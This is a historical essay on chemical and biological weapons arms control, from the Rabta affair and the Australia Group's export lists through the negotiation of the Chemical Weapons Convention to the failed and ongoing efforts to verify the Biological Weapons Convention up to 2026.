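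West German intelligence had mentioned Rabta to its government in June 1987. But for more than five years it had also believed that Libya was making chemical weapons at another site, Abu Kammash, and it withdrew that assessment only in October 1988. The mistake may have made Bonn slow to act on the warning about Rabta. The United States first pressed the West German government in private, then lost patience and made its accusations public just before an international conference on chemical weapons in Paris in January 1989. Some Germans had reason to be sceptical, since American aircraft had bombed Tripoli in 1986 and clashed with Libyan fighter jets only days before the conference. But German newspapers and investigators soon confirmed much of what Washington had said about the suppliers. In March 1990 American officials said the plant had begun making small quantities of mustard gas and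 nerve agents. German intelligence agreed about the mustard gas but doubted that Libya could make nerve agents there.

Brockmann writes that the affair led to significantly stronger export controls. It seems to have sped up a change that had already begun, since West Germany had required licences for certain chemical plants and equipment since August 1984, and the Australia Group discussed a warning list for chemical equipment in April 1988, months before the affair became public. The group adopted the warning list in December 1989, drafted a control list in May 1991 and agreed on export controls that December. According to Lee, Mathews drew up the equipment list too.

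West Germany had the relevant rule throughout the later stages of construction at Rabta, so a list could not correct what had gone wrong. Its export office had about 80 staff, few with technical training, to handle some 80,000 applications a year. Companies did not need a licence to export equipment to other industrial countries, and the law required officials to interfere with trade as little as possible. After Rabta, the government proposed more customs officers, a ban on Germans working on such projects abroad, and prison terms of up to 15 years. Parliament passed some measures in 1989, but members of the governing parties delayed others and wanted shorter prison terms.

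Prosecutors elsewhere had also achieved little. Zanders found that only one company in a member country was successfully prosecuted between 1984 and early 1990. Melchemie, a Dutch trading firm that had shipped listed chemicals to Iraq, was fined 100,000 guilders.

### Adding microbes

The group put biological weapons on its agenda in December 1989 and adopted guidelines in June 1990. In December 1991 members agreed to control exports of certain microorganisms and toxins, along with one item of biological equipment. Official accounts attribute these controls to evidence that weapons programmes were diverting civilian materials. Rabta probably also contributed, since West Germany's proposals of February 1989 had already included equipment for making biological weapons. The 1991 Gulf War then made voters in many member countries less willing to tolerate such exports.

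The group's first published biological list appeared in 1992. IDSA (2008), an Indian defence institute, counts 18 bacteria, 25 viruses, 14 toxins and four rickettsiae (bacteria that live inside cells) on it. The group could not simply copy its approach to chemicals, because the size of a biological order reveals little about the buyer's intentions. Many of the organisms also occur in nature, so refusing an export might not stop a determined buyer from getting them. Controlling equipment was more promising, but members did not complete their biological equipment controls until 1993.

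### Australia's role and America's

The United States had the first list, most of the intelligence and many of the ideas. In 1989 it proposed that members notify one another when they refused a licence, and that September it announced that it would control 50 chemicals. All members agreed to license the same number in 1991. An American agency wrote the chronology that credits Washington with several of the group's proposals, so it may overstate the American role. But smaller members clearly depended on American information, because few of them had intelligence services that could trace a pump from Frankfurt through Hong Kong to Libya.

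Australia convened and ran the group and supplied some of its technical expertise, which was a real achievement but a narrower one than the group's name suggests. Some coordination would probably have happened without Australia, because the United States and five European governments had already agreed on the general approach in the spring of 1984. But the European Community then took almost five years to adopt a common rule, while Australia's informal group had a shared list within months of the proposal.

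The group also depended on middle powers that had relevant exports to block. Most of the companies known to have supplied Iraq and Libya were European, so American controls alone could not have stopped them. West Germany and Britain mattered most because of the size of their chemical industries, which makes the group's early record weaker evidence of what countries like Australia can do without them. Smaller exporters such as the Netherlands could also matter. When a Dutch subsidiary of a British firm planned to build a pesticide plant in Iran, the United States suspected that the plant could make a nerve agent precursor and lobbied within the group. The Dutch government intervened to block the sale after receiving a promise of confidentiality. Iran turned to Swiss and Italian companies, which also withdrew under American pressure, and by early 1990 European diplomats believed that construction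 had stopped.

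## 1989 to 1997: the Chemical Weapons Convention is agreed

By 1989 negotiators in Geneva had spent six years drafting a chemical weapons ban under a formal mandate. They worked from a constantly updated draft called the rolling text, using square brackets and footnotes to mark whatever they still disputed. It eventually grew to more than 200 pages. Shortly before the negotiations ended, a fifth of it was still in brackets or footnotes, according to *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, an account by McCormack, a Melbourne law lecturer.

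### What was stuck

The negotiators defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts as one unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A simple list of forbidden chemicals would have missed any agent invented later and outlawed some chemicals that industry needs, such as phosgene, which plastics makers use in bulk.

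This definition leaves few loopholes, but inspectors cannot observe what a chemical is intended for. They also needed lists of chemicals to tell them which factories to visit, and governments argued over the entries until the last summer of the negotiations. Some wanted to list botulinum toxin because the biological weapons treaty had no inspectors. Others thought that listing two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, was enough to show that the ban covered toxins, and only those two were listed.

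Factories were a harder problem than arsenals, which governments could open themselves. In the West, most plants that could make weapon agents belonged to companies with trade secrets and legal protection against searches. The negotiators disagreed about how many of these plants to cover. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the German chairman's commentary, describes three camps. One wanted thorough inspection of a few plants ("deep and narrow"), another wanted light inspection of many ("broad and shallow"), and a third wanted to cover only plants that made listed chemicals. Even whether to inspect a "plant" or a "plant site" became a political dispute. In the end, companies declared whole sites, and inspectors concentrated on the relevant plant within them.

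Several other disputes had little to do with industry. In February 1992 a Chinese delegate, Hu Xiaodi, listed challenge inspections, the make-up of the governing council, abandoned weapons and trade among the major questions still open, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the 614th Plenary Meeting* (1992).

### The Canberra conference

In September 1989 Australia brought government officials and chemical industry representatives from 66 countries to Canberra. There, companies from all the major chemical-producing and exporting countries met for the first time to discuss how the convention would work in practice.

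The Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, told chemical companies that they had nothing to fear from a treaty with credible inspections. Hawke (1989), in *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons*, argued that it would let them make and sell chemicals freely for civilian purposes, whereas without it honest traders would remain under suspicion. The scandal over West German companies at Rabta was only months old, so his audience had just seen the harm suspicion could do. Governments were also adding chemicals to their export control lists, and a company might reasonably prefer a few days of inspections to a growing number of licence applications.

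The chemical industry committed to a workable treaty, and its representatives then stayed in close contact with the delegations in Geneva. Evans considered their involvement very important to the negotiations. The final rules include protections that companies could be expected to want: high thresholds for bulk chemicals, limits on the number and length of inspections, and an annex on confidential information. Governments with large chemical industries wanted much the same, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the companies.

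### The schedules and their thresholds

The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains weapon agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and a few precursors that need little further processing to become weapons. A country may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. Schedule 2 contains other chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in very large quantities, and Schedule 3 contains risky chemicals that industry does make on that scale.

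| Chemicals | Examples | Declare above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Every permitted facility, except laboratories making under 100 g | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
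| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, chloropicrin, triethanolamine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Solvents, dyes | 200 tonnes at one site | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to plants that produce, process or consume the chemical, while the Schedule 3 thresholds apply only to producers. According to the Conference on Disarmament's note, leaving out plants that consume Schedule 3 chemicals was part of a bargain over which chemicals stayed on the lists.

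The last two rows were the most contentious. A factory that makes no listed chemical may still have the equipment to make one. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, often with fluorine or sulphur, so plants that handle those elements deserve closer attention. Many developing countries did not want inspectors in such plants at all. The chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, concluded that nobody could settle the question in theory. His draft required companies to report basic data from the start but delayed inspections until the convention's fourth year, when members would have some experience to go on.

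Inspections also become lighter further down the table. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice and an inspection of up to 96 hours, while a Schedule 3 plant gets 120 hours' notice and an inspection of up to 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined, so a country with a thousand such sites would have at most 2 per cent of them inspected each year.

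### One plant, step by step

Suppose a Belgian company makes 300 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink and dye makers. That is far above the one-tonne threshold, so Belgian law requires the company to report to a national authority, and Belgium declares the site to the OPCW. The declaration covers the location, the owner, the quantities made in recent years and what the product is for. Belgium sends a forecast before each year begins and a report after it ends.

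Because the output also exceeds ten tonnes, inspectors visit the plant. On the first visit they assess how much risk it poses, based partly on how easily it could switch to making a more dangerous chemical. The OPCW and the Belgian government then normally negotiate a facility agreement, which sets out where inspectors may go and what they may do there. Later visits depend on the assessed risk and are limited to two a year.

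A visit starts with a briefing by the plant's managers. The inspectors then follow the chemical through the plant, from the delivery of raw materials through the reactors to storage and waste treatment, and compare what they see with the company's records. They check whether the declared quantities are right, whether any thiodiglycol is missing and, above all, whether the plant has made a Schedule 1 chemical. They can ask for samples, which plant staff normally take while the inspectors watch. The inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the company within 24 hours of finishing, and the Belgian government can comment on the final report.

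The inspectors cannot follow the thiodiglycol to a customer abroad, so the exporting and importing countries both report their yearly trade in it, and the OPCW compares the figures. The figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, which makes this check weaker than the visit to the plant.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

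Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared, and a government with a secret weapons plant is unlikely to declare it. The negotiators therefore also wanted challenge inspections, but they disagreed on almost every detail. Some delegations would have given the inspected country a few hours to prepare, others 72 or 144 hours, and one proposal allowed six months. Some wanted nearly unrestricted access, while others would have let the inspected country limit inspectors to a flight over the site in exceptional cases.

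Under the final rules, a member sends its request for an inspection to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member governing body, the Executive Council. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of all its members (31 governments) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Governments had also considered requiring the council's approval before an inspection could go ahead. A country could then have blocked an inspection by persuading enough friendly governments to withhold their votes, whereas under the final rules it has to persuade 31 governments to vote against the inspection within 12 hours.

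The inspected government learns which site is involved at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It must let them inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival, so it has up to five days' notice. During that time it must record the vehicles leaving the site, and inspectors can check them. Five days may be enough to move munitions but perhaps not to remove every chemical trace from concrete and paint, which is one reason the earlier laboratory work mattered.

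Inside the site, inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and insist that instruments be set to show only whether listed chemicals are present. The host may also limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random, or admit only one inspector. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons.

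Some participants in the debate already thought the result was too weak. *Wilton Park Arms Control Seminars* (1992), notes from a meeting that September, refers to "weakened challenge provisions" and suggests that the checks on destroying old stocks might be excessive by comparison. In the convention's first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a government with something to hide.

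### Trade with members and non-members

The convention restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Members may not supply them with Schedule 1 chemicals. For Schedule 2 chemicals, members at first had to obtain a certificate stating the end use, but since April 2000 the trade has been banned. Schedule 3 chemicals still require a certificate. Thiodiglycol is a Schedule 2 chemical, so a sale like the 500 tonnes that Iraq bought in 1983 would have been illegal from April 2000 until Iraq joined the convention in 2009. The chairman's draft of June 1992 left out such limits and relied on the general duty not to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, but the negotiators added the limits that summer.

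Trade among members caused a bigger quarrel. Many developing countries argued that countries that had accepted inspectors should no longer face the Australia Group's export controls. Exporting countries insisted on their sovereign right to control what they sold. Article XI of the convention bars members from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations, but leaves each government to review its own rules. In August 1992 Australia's ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, promised on the group's behalf that its members would review their controls with the aim of removing them for countries in full compliance. The promise had no deadline, and one delegation still complained in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) that the treaty should have dismantled the group. That delegation declined to endorse the text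 but did not block it.

### Australia's complete draft

Until 1992, the negotiators discussed each disputed point separately. A delegation might have given way on inspections in exchange for a concession on trade, but trade was discussed in another meeting, so the delegation held its position.

Evans (1990) warned in a speech that the date for finishing the treaty would keep slipping unless the talks gained new momentum. In *Arms Control, Disarmament and Security in the Post-Cold War World*, Evans (1992) told a Canberra audience that by mid-1991 the Australian government had decided to try to change how the talks worked. Its officials consulted other delegations intensively and then wrote a complete draft treaty, with a compromise on every open point. Evans presented it in Geneva on 19 March 1992 as document CD/1143.

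Australia's draft reused all the language that delegations had already agreed and added new wording only where they had not. Australia stressed that the draft was not an alternative to the rolling text, but a demonstration that the existing text could be finished. Governments therefore only had to decide whether they could accept the whole package. A rival text would have encouraged them to reopen old bargains or table rival texts of their own. Twenty-three of the conference's 39 members publicly welcomed the draft, a response McCormack calls unprecedented.

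The Australian draft's method survived better than some of its clauses. Evans had also recommended that von Wagner use the draft to write a chairman's text between sessions, and von Wagner did produce one. The American analyst Amy Smithson, whom McCormack quotes, credited Australia with breaking the impasse, in part by leaving some procedures for a preparatory commission to settle after the signing. The final treaty also left some procedures to a commission. McCormack adds that the final text drew heavily on the Australian one. The committee's own report instead traces the chairman's first complete paper to the official text of January 1992 and to solutions from von Wagner and the diplomats who led the working groups. Both accounts can be true, because the Australian draft consisted largely of the same official text.

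Australia's proposal on riot control agents, such as tear gas, failed. Its draft, CD/1143, exempted them from the treaty altogether, as the United States wanted. *What Policy for Disabling Chemicals* (1992), an editorial in a specialist bulletin on the negotiations, warned that this would permit their unrestricted use in war. Ron Morris, of the Australian Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (1992), conceded in a letter that the draft did not meet this concern, and noted that a narrower exemption would require the United States to change its policy. In the last weeks before the June draft, a group that included China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan proposed its own language. The final treaty bans riot control agents as a method of warfare but allows police to use them. O'Sullivan, an Australian, led the talks that removed his country's proposed exemption.

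### How the German chair closed the deal

Von Wagner took over the negotiating committee in January 1992, with instructions to finish that year. He had some practical experience of challenge inspections, the most sensitive subject in the talks. According to Risse (1992), he reported from trial inspections at a large chemical works and an air base that challenge inspections could work even at very large sites, provided the suspicion was specific enough and the inspectors were properly trained and equipped.

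He issued a full working paper on 18 May. On 9 June he reorganised the talks, assigning one ambassador to moderate each dispute and naming "main advocates" for the opposing positions. Algeria's ambassador moderated the dispute over trade, with India and the United States as advocates. Sweden's moderated the dispute over industrial inspections, with Iran and the Netherlands as advocates. Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who later chaired the talks on verifying the biological weapons ban, moderated the dispute over the Executive Council. Most delegations had first wanted about 30 seats, but the council had to be larger because every region and every country with a large chemical industry expected a place.

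The moderators had less than two weeks to settle the open issues. On 22 June von Wagner issued a complete draft that recorded what they had settled and added his own solutions for the rest. Governments studied it over a recess and negotiated a limited number of changes, and he presented the revised treaty in August as a single package. He said the allocation of council seats was balanced because "everybody was equally unhappy with it".

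This worked, but Mexico complained that the real negotiations had stopped after the second version and that the chairman had tied a proposal about voting in the council to unrelated matters. Mexico and Cuba still accepted the text, and both warned that delay could endanger what the talks had achieved. The conference sent the convention to the UN General Assembly on 3 September 1992, and 130 countries signed it in Paris in January 1993.

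### Who made the treaty?

McCormack writes that the talks would clearly not have ended in 1992 without Australia. McCormack's article focuses "unashamedly" on Australian initiatives and thanks Australian officials for their help. But the UN Secretary-General and the foreign ministers of Germany, Japan and the Netherlands also singled out Australia for praise at the signing, and they had no obvious reason to flatter it.

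The United States and the Soviet Union had by far the largest stockpiles of chemical weapons. On 23 September 1989, the day after the Canberra conference closed, they made a separate agreement to exchange data on these weapons and visit each other's sites. In June 1990 they agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. That agreement never entered into force, but it showed that both were willing to give up most of their weapons, something no middle power could have arranged.

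They were not yet willing to give up all of them. The United States wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty, and it reserved the right to retaliate in kind if attacked. Countries without such weapons saw this as a double standard favouring the strong. On 13 May 1991, soon after the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush dropped both conditions and called for a treaty within a year. According to von Wagner's note, the compromises that made the ban "absolutely non-discriminatory" came that summer, and the real sense of urgency arose the same year. Australia began its push for a complete text at about the same time. In December 1991, three months before Evans presented the draft, the General Assembly called by consensus for the talks to finish in 1992.

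The superpowers also limited what the treaty could contain. The United States had proposed very intrusive challenge inspections in 1984, but retreated once the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987 and American officials had to consider inspectors at their own secret sites. In February 1992 Russia announced that it could not guarantee to destroy its stocks within the planned ten years. French, Iranian and Argentine diplomats worked on a solution, but it also depended on private talks between Moscow and Washington. The solution let Russia start slowly, ask for an extension, and convert some weapons plants to civilian use instead of demolishing them.

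The superpowers probably made a treaty possible in 1991, and middle powers probably produced the text while agreement was still possible. None of the ambassadors who moderated the final disputes came from a superpower, though a Russian led the group that prepared the final editing. Australia proposed the idea of a complete package, and Morris also chaired the working group on industrial inspections. The chairman who imposed the package came from Germany, a much larger state. The middle powers were also divided. Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan spent much of 1992 opposing Australia and its allies, and they improved the treaty's treatment of riot control agents.

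Middle powers also brought the convention into force. It needed 65 ratifications, and *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), a fact sheet published by the Federation of American Scientists, records that Hungary supplied the last of them on 31 October 1996, which meant the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997. The United States, Russia and China were not among the 65. American chemical companies, which stood to lose customers in member countries if the United States stayed out, lobbied for the treaty. The US Senate approved it on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

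## 1991 to 2026: attempts to verify the biological weapons ban

When chemical weapons inspectors started work in 1997, the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 22 years with no inspectors of its own. The convention's members may not develop, make or keep microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. As in the chemical treaty, whether an activity is allowed depends on its purpose, but the biological treaty gives nobody the job of checking that purpose.

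### A ban without inspectors

In the late 1960s Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately, because talks on a joint ban with chemical weapons had stalled. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. No other government admitted having any, so there was no known stockpile whose destruction other governments wanted to observe. Many military planners also doubted that biological weapons were much use in battle. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and a quick treaty without them seemed a reasonable compromise.

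The bargain left enforcement to what *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) calls self-policing. A government that suspects another must find the evidence itself. It can then ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, one of those five, was secretly running the largest biological weapons programme ever built. In 1979 anthrax from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons work in 1992, but Russian diplomats later brought up the tainted-meat explanation again in the talks on verification.

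The members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they asked for more. The forms for these confidence-building measures cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Nobody checks the answers, and a member that files nothing faces no penalty. Fewer than half the members filed in a typical year until the late 2010s, but by 2023 roughly 100 of 185 did.

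### Twenty-one measures

In 1991, several governments wanted to start negotiating inspections. The United States blocked this because it thought no international body could verify the ban, and agreed only to a technical study by government experts. The Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth chaired the expert group, known as VEREX, which met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993.

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) assesses 21 measures, twelve that work from outside a site and nine that require going in. The experts judged each by six criteria:

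- how much information it provides, how good that information is, and what it misses
- whether it can tell forbidden work from permitted work
- whether it can settle doubts about a country's compliance
- what technology, staff and equipment it needs
- what it costs, and what legal, safety and organisational problems it raises
- how it affects research, industry and trade secrets

Satellites did badly because microbiological work has few distinctive features visible from above. Sampling outside a site's fence also did badly, because an inspector would probably miss the relevant microbe and, even after finding it, might not be able to show where it came from. Declarations looked more useful. No government is likely to declare a weapons plant, but leaving out a site that others know about raises questions.

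The experts agreed that no single measure could establish whether a country was breaking the treaty. They examined five combinations as examples, including one of declarations, information sharing, satellite images and visual inspection. Some combinations achieved more than their parts would separately, for instance by showing inspectors where to look. But weaknesses also accumulated, and some remained in every combination. The experts most often wanted to combine other measures with declarations and, among on-site measures, with inspections. They also warned that many measures depended on agreed lists of agents, which would be difficult to draw up.

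By then, the Netherlands and Canada had run trial inspections at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had done so at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three said the visits had not compromised commercial secrets.

The group concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the convention. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation to the later negotiations, calls the results vague and inconclusive. The report was cautious because it needed the consent of governments that did not want inspections, but it gave supporters enough to proceed when American policy changed. The Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but thought more openness could deter cheating.

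### The draft protocol

In September 1994 the members set up a negotiating group, which was again open to all of them and chaired by Tóth. Its mandate called for measures that were reliable, cost-effective and as non-intrusive as possible (Dando and Whitby 2025). The mandate also covered definitions of terms, at Russia's insistence, and trade and scientific cooperation, at the insistence of developing countries.

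Middle powers did much of the drafting. In the Ad Hoc Group (1996), a British diplomat led the talks on compliance, an Iranian led those on definitions, and Tóth himself handled confidence-building. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, counted more than 450 working papers, of which South Africa submitted 78, Britain 44, Russia 27 and the United States 16.

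By 2001 the draft had grown to 343 pages, full of brackets marking disputed text. In March Tóth issued a complete text with his own compromises on the open points, as the German chairman of the chemical talks had done nine years earlier.

| Situation | Draft protocol | Convention alone |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reporting | Mandatory declarations of the most relevant sites | Yearly forms that many members do not file |
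| Routine checks | Random visits, at most seven per country a year, each by up to four people for up to two days | None |
| An unclear declaration | Letters, then a meeting, then possibly a visit | None |
| A suspected attack or suspicious outbreak | A field investigation | A possible UN investigation, if the country concerned invites it |
| A suspected weapons site | An investigation of the site | None |

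Countries would have to declare sites including biodefence centres, laboratories with the highest level of containment, places that worked with listed agents, and some production plants. National surveys suggested that Canada would have to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy about 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. Pearson and colleagues assumed 2,500 sites worldwide, of which inspectors would visit about 90, or 3.6 per cent, each year.

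Governments also held practice visits and reported on 11 of them between July 1996 and December 2000. The hosts included Australia, Austria, Brazil, Britain, Germany, Iran, Spain, Switzerland and the Nordic countries. Most of the sites made vaccines or drugs, and two were biodefence facilities. Pearson and colleagues conclude that the visits posed minimal risk to commercial or military secrets. This is good evidence about the harm a visit might do, especially since foreign observers attended several. It is much weaker evidence about whether a visit would detect a violation, because every host cooperated and presumably had nothing to hide.

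### The American refusal

When the negotiators met in July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July the American ambassador said the United States could not support it, even with changes.

*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argued mainly that the model for verifying the chemical weapons ban did not suit biology. For economic reasons, a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment make chemical precursors, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, that were potentially relevant. Inspectors would therefore visit a random sample from an almost random selection of facilities, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat.

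Mahley also thought that visits would find almost nothing at a guilty site while endangering secrets at innocent ones. A competitor who knew a drug plant's overall capacity, for example, would learn something about the size of its market. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any participant and so the most to protect. Mahley also objected to other delegations' demands that export control groups dissolve once the protocol was in force.

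Pearson and colleagues replied that the draft was meant to cover the most relevant sites rather than every possible one, and that American negotiators had themselves pressed for fewer biodefence and production sites on the list. They argued that seven visits a year would hardly burden an industry in which the US Food and Drug Administration carried out some 22,000 inspections. They also noted that Mahley had told Congress in September 2000 that chemical inspections had not exposed the secrets of the Pentagon or American companies, and that secrets could be protected equally well in biology.

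They are more convincing than their opponents about secrets, but their case on detection is weaker. They reply that the mandate did not mention uncovering illicit activity, and their own ratings of how well each measure would deter cheating are estimates that nobody could test. The two sides also meant different things by verification. According to an article published by the Arms Control Association, the United States called a treaty verifiable only if violations could be detected with high confidence before they became a military threat. The protocol was never meant to pass that test. The disagreement has lasted. When UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, asked four experts from India, Canada, Russia and the United States what biological verification means, their views still varied.

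The United States also had less to gain from declarations than most middle powers, which have few other sources of information. Lacey (2001), a State Department official, had told Congress that catching cheats required national intelligence. A country with its own satellites and spies learns little from a declaration.

### What the allies said

Other countries' replies to the US decision were disappointed but mild. *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen 2001) reports that the European Union, in a statement Norway joined, rejected the American view that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Australia said that no verification was absolute but that the protocol would make cheating harder. It added that the talks had other problems, including countries that wanted weaker checks or an end to export controls. Brazil said that no treaty was foolproof.

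None of them was willing to finish the protocol without the United States. They could have tried, as the governments behind the 1997 landmine ban had, but a scheme built on laboratory visits would have lost much of its point without the country that had the largest biotechnology industry. Iran said the scheme needed every country with advanced biotechnology. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the delegations could not even agree on a final report because they disagreed over whether to blame Washington.

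Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted permitted quantities of each agent, below which a country would count as compliant, which would have let a country hide a small weapons programme. China and Russia wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks from the draft. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security. In May, China, Iran, Pakistan and others had rejected Tóth's text as a basis for talks. Nine countries demanded binding rules on exports.

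Ward had an interest in spreading the blame, but these demands are on record in the group's working papers. The support in July meant less than it appears to, because accepting a text as a basis for talks committed governments to little, and Rissanen reports suspicions that some did so only because they expected the United States to refuse. Mexico and Cuba had accepted the chemical treaty in 1992 despite similar objections. Nobody knows whether Iran, China and Russia would have done the same in 2001, because the American statement meant they never had to decide.

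### Why chemistry got inspectors and biology did not

The usual explanation is that the amounts involved are so small. According to Ward, a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill thousands of people, and equipment in a single room could produce it. A government could grow a stockpile from starter cultures within days of deciding to attack, so it would not need to keep one. Chemical inspectors compare a plant's quantities with its records, but that check does not work for amounts this small.

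That is a strong argument against expecting inspectors to find a small programme, but a large enough one can be detected from the quantities it uses. The old American plant for bacterial weapons at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, together with the plant that filled the munitions, needed 858 workers and two million gallons of water a day. In 1995 UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the food on which bacteria multiply, than its hospitals could have used. Iraq then admitted to having made anthrax and botulinum toxin. Those inspectors had powers that Iraq, as a defeated country, could not refuse, and the protocol would have offered nothing comparable.

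Traces of biological agents are also weaker evidence of a weapons program than traces of chemical ones. Sarin does not occur in nature, so finding it in soil is close to proof that somebody made it. But anthrax bacteria live in soil in many countries, and a vaccine maker may have good reason to keep them. The chemical negotiators could also draw on 15 years of Finnish work on laboratory methods. Biologists had no equivalent, and the VEREX experts noted that tests did not yet exist for some agents. Detection lagged behind partly because of the nature of biological agents and partly because nobody had funded the necessary work.

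The drug industry's position mattered mainly in the United States. Chemical companies had reason to welcome inspections after Rabta, but American drug companies had faced no comparable scandal and opposed routine visits. European governments supported the protocol even though their countries also had large drug industries.

Whether the great powers consented seems to have decided the outcome. Chemical inspections already cover ricin, a toxin that falls under both treaties, so a weapon's biological origin does not by itself prevent inspection. By 1991 Washington and Moscow both wanted a chemical treaty, and each wanted to watch the other destroy a stockpile it had admitted to. Neither admitted to having biological weapons, so inspectors would have had no declared stockpiles to count, and their inspections would still have been intrusive. Washington doubted that inspections could work, and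 Moscow was suspected of continuing its programme. Tóth used the same method as the chairman of the chemical negotiations and had similar support from middle powers, but the method could only complete an agreement that the largest states already wanted.

### Peer reviews and a new working group

The members' review conference in late 2001 also failed to agree on a final declaration. The editorial *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC* described the United States' proposals as mostly old ideas for voluntary national measures. For the next two decades, members exchanged views at yearly meetings that could not negotiate anything binding.

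Some governments volunteered for peer reviews, in which the host invites foreign experts, explains how it carries out the convention, and may show them a laboratory. France proposed the reviews in 2011 and held the first in Paris in 2013. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg followed with a joint review, and Morocco held one too. In 2018 Georgia showed foreign experts a laboratory in Tbilisi where Russia had alleged secret weapons work, but Russia kept making the allegation. Peer reviews help officials learn from one another but do little to settle disputes, because the host picks the site and a government with something to hide need not take part.

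In 2022 Russia made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the convention, alleging weapons work by the United States and Ukraine. The council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation. That December, the convention's members nevertheless agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification among its seven topics. Brazil now chairs the group, with vice-chairs from France and Georgia. It decides by consensus and reports to the next review conference, in 2027.

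The group's most concrete plans are for two permanent bodies, one to help developing countries with peaceful biology and one to review new science. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) traces parts of the science proposal to the chemical treaty's advisory board. At the August 2026 session, delegates agreed on a section about the yearly declarations and on how to choose the science body's reporting committee. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), they had by then formally or informally accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft report.

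The figure overstates the progress. Agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. The text on verification mostly lists what later talks might discuss, and even full agreement on the report would not provide any inspectors.

Delegations still disagree over export controls, and the chair asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for a compromise. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the delegations that had objected to the general direction in recent sessions. The United States questioned language on legally binding verification and resisted letting donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for developing countries. Delegations also disagreed about whether the new bodies should themselves work by consensus.

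The group's last five working days are 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

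## 1992 to 2026: the Australia Group's growth and results

The Biological Weapons Convention never got inspectors, so export licensing remained one of the few practical checks on the trade in microbes and fermenters. The Australia Group had begun by denying Iraq a handful of chemicals. By 1992 it was licensing exports of 50 chemicals and had published its first list of microbes. Most of the rules it has added since then address ways of getting around a control list.

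### Rules against shopping around

Even when members share a control list, a buyer refused by one can try a supplier in another. Each member decides licence applications itself, may reach a different decision from the same paperwork even after careful review, and may not know that another member has refused. In June 1993 members agreed on procedures for respecting one another's refusals of listed items, according to press releases collected by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls. A member that refuses a licence reports it to the chair in a denial notification, and the other members receive a copy.

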